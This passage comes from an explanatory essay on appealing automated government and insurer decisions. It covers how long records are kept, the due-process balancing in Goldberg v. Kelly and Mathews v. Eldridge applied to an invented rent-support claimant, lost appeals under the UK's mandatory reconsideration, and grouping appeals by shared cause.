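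How long to keep these records depends on how late a challenge can arrive. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, organisations using high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That would be too short for people like the Australian job seekers whom officials asked in 2025 about payments lost in 2022. A better minimum would run until the last date on which anyone could contest the decision, plus the time it takes to resolve a challenge. An objection should also stop any scheduled deletion. Long storage creates a privacy risk, particularly with medical files, so the organisation should limit access to old records to staff handling an appeal.

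### What Goldberg and Mathews require

Not every decision needs a hearing and an independent panel. Two US Supreme Court cases from the 1970s offer a way to decide how much review is enough. They interpret the constitutional right to due process, which binds governments but not private lenders. A bank could still use the same approach.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the court held that a welfare recipient must get a hearing before payments stop, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on while waiting. New York City had ended payments after a written review and offered a full hearing only afterwards. The court allowed the earlier hearing to be fairly informal, but the recipient had to be able to speak to the decision-maker in person, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker could not have taken part in the original decision. Written arguments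 alone weren't enough, since many recipients could not write well enough to make their case. In a passage that Landau and colleagues quote, the court said a hearing has to suit the "capacities and circumstances" of the people it is for.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) went the other way. George Eldridge received disability benefits. Officials reviewed his questionnaire and medical reports, told him why they thought his disability had ended, and let him reply in writing. They then stopped the payments, with a full hearing available later. The court held that this was enough, after weighing three factors:

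1. The private interest: what the person stands to lose, and for how long.
2. The risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take.

On the first factor, the court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need, so Eldridge was less likely than a welfare recipient to be destitute. On the second, it thought doctors' reports made written review more reliable than it would be in a dispute about someone's honesty. On the third, it reasoned that hearings before every termination would cost money, including benefits paid to people who turned out to be ineligible.

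The court probably underestimated Eldridge's needs. Justice Brennan noted in his dissent that after the payments stopped, the family lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed. The majority itself recognised that a final decision could take more than a year.

The second factor is also hard to measure. The two sides in *Mathews* cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%. The high figure covered only people who had appealed after losing a reconsideration, while the low one covered a much larger group of decisions, most of which never reached that stage. Neither figure gives the share of all decisions that were wrong. The random audit of unanswered cases described earlier would have been more useful to the court than either.

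### Denise's rent support

Denise, an invented claimant, receives $900 a month towards her rent. The agency's software matches her with the wages of another woman with the same name, and the agency plans to stop the payments. The agency has 1,000 such matches, of which 400 are wrong.

The first factor strongly favours Denise. The benefit is based on need, as in *Goldberg*, and back pay won't undo an eviction. The second factor depends on which safeguard the agency is considering. Suppose a 20-minute phone call costs $15 and half of the wrongly matched people can clear up the mistake that way. The agency would spend $15,000 to prevent 200 wrongful cuts, or $75 each. It would be hard to argue that the government's interest outweighs preventing those cuts.

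Whether to hold a hearing before the cut is harder to decide. After the calls, 200 wrong matches and 600 right ones remain. Suppose 120 of the wrongly matched people and 60 of the rightly matched people ask for a hearing, which takes a month to arrange and costs $400. If the same people would ask whether the hearing came before or after the cut, the hearings cost the same either way. The extra cost of holding them first is a month's payments to the 60 ineligible people, or $54,000, some of which the agency may recover. In return, 120 eligible households keep their rent support. If their support were cut first and they had to wait a year, as people did in *Mathews*, each would be owed $10,800 by the end.

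The agency could object that continued payments would encourage more people to ask for hearings. If all 600 ineligible people did, a month's payments to them would cost $540,000, and the additional 540 hearings would cost $216,000. This is a problem for Denise's side, and the court raised a similar concern in *Mathews*. But most wage disputes depend on documents, such as a letter from the employer, so the agency could settle many of them in writing and hold full hearings only for the rest. It could also hold hearings sooner.

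For Denise, the factors support a phone call first and, if she still disagrees, a short hearing before the cut. For a $10 reduction caused by a rounding rule, a corrected calculation on request would probably be enough. The comparison still leaves out 80 wrongly matched people who didn't resolve the mistake by phone or ask for a hearing, because both *Goldberg* and *Mathews* mainly protect people who respond.

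### Appeals lost between stages

Since 2013, people who dispute most DWP benefit decisions have had to ask for a Mandatory Reconsideration before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. HMRC uses the same two stages for Child Benefit. In Ministry of Justice statistics, new social security appeals fell from more than 500,000 in 2012-13 to a little over 100,000 in 2014-15.

Some of this fall may be good news. A reconsideration can correct a mistyped income in days, without a hearing. The DWP was also making fewer of the decisions that had led to many earlier appeals, particularly those on fitness for work. The national totals don't show how much of the fall came from these causes and how much from claimants giving up.

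In recent years, tribunals have changed about two-thirds of the decisions that reached a hearing on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. This gives some reason to worry, because far fewer of these cases should have succeeded if reconsideration had been catching most mistakes. Tribunals often hear evidence in person that the DWP did not have, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the reconsideration was careless. But someone who stopped after the reconsideration never got the chance to give that evidence.

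Suppose 1,000 people lose a reconsideration. Of these, 400 appeal and two-thirds, or about 267, win. The 600 who stop probably have weaker cases on average, but if only one in five would have won, another 120 good appeals were never made. The DWP could estimate the number by sending a random sample of the 600 files to the tribunal's judges and telephoning the claimants for their side.

People found fit for work could receive a sickness benefit while they appealed, but not during the compulsory reconsideration that came first, which the DWP had no deadline to complete. In *Connor* (2020), the High Court ruled that this was a disproportionate obstacle to reaching the tribunal.

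US health insurance has a similar gap. For every 100 denials that marketplace insurers upheld on appeal in 2024, independent reviewers received only about 3 cases, according to KFF. Many of the other denials may not have qualified for independent review, so fewer valid appeals may have been lost than the gap suggests, but the figures don't show how many fewer.

In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own denial of care, in full or in part, must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. Benefit agencies could do the same. People could still withdraw, but a case would no longer end because someone didn't request the second stage. Where automatic referral would overwhelm the tribunal, an agency could at least let people request both stages in their first letter.

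### Too many appeals

One objection to making appeals easier is that they will overwhelm reviewers. AI tools have already made long complaints easier to write, and doubling the caseload of a reviewer who has 16 minutes per case will not improve their work. A council that pays for more appeals may also have less money for care.

But many objections have the same cause, and reviewers can often deal with them together. Suppose Ruth's council receives 1,200 objections in a month, and 800 come from people whose nurse visited in the afternoon, when their medicine was working. Reviewing these separately, at an hour each, would take 800 hours. If the council instead spends 20 hours confirming the fault and then ten minutes checking each person's care log, it needs about 153 hours. Checking another 500 people who had afternoon visits but never objected would take about 83 more. The total is less than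 a third of the 800 hours and covers 1,300 people.

After a late payroll check on open Child Benefit cases, HMRC reversed thousands of suspensions without new evidence from the families.

To find shared causes, reviewers have to record why each successful appeal succeeded. Landau and colleagues list several sources of error, which call for different corrections:

| What went wrong | Who else may be affected | Correction at the source |
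|---|---|---|
| Poor or irrelevant training data | People with similar features | Retrain the model and decide their cases again |
| A rule in the software that doesn't match the law | Everyone the rule was applied to | Fix the rule and recalculate every case |
| Wrong or incomplete data about the person | Others whose data came from the same source | Correct the source and check its other records |
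| An official misread the output | Cases handled with the same screen or guidance | Change the display and retrain staff |
| An ordinary prediction error | No particular group | Correct this case and publish the error rate |

The last row shows why grouping can't replace individual appeals. A model can make mistakes even when its data and rules are right, and a reviewer who looks only for patterns will dismiss those mistakes as isolated complaints. Grouping can also hide a second problem in the same file. Correcting for the afternoon visit might restore five points to a person who needs seven, and the other two could depend on an answer about meals that nobody else has disputed. The council should close her case only if the group correction gives her everything she asked for.

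Landau and colleagues recommend monitoring the number and type of challenges, because a high rate may indicate a flaw in the system. They also want agencies to test the appeal process before launch, on realistic cases and with the people who will have to use it, and to plan how they would stop using the software if people can't contest its decisions effectively. Stopping will be difficult for an agency that has dismissed the staff who used to make the decisions. Agencies should therefore keep enough of these staff to handle appeals, and to take over the decisions if the appeals show that the software should be withdrawn.
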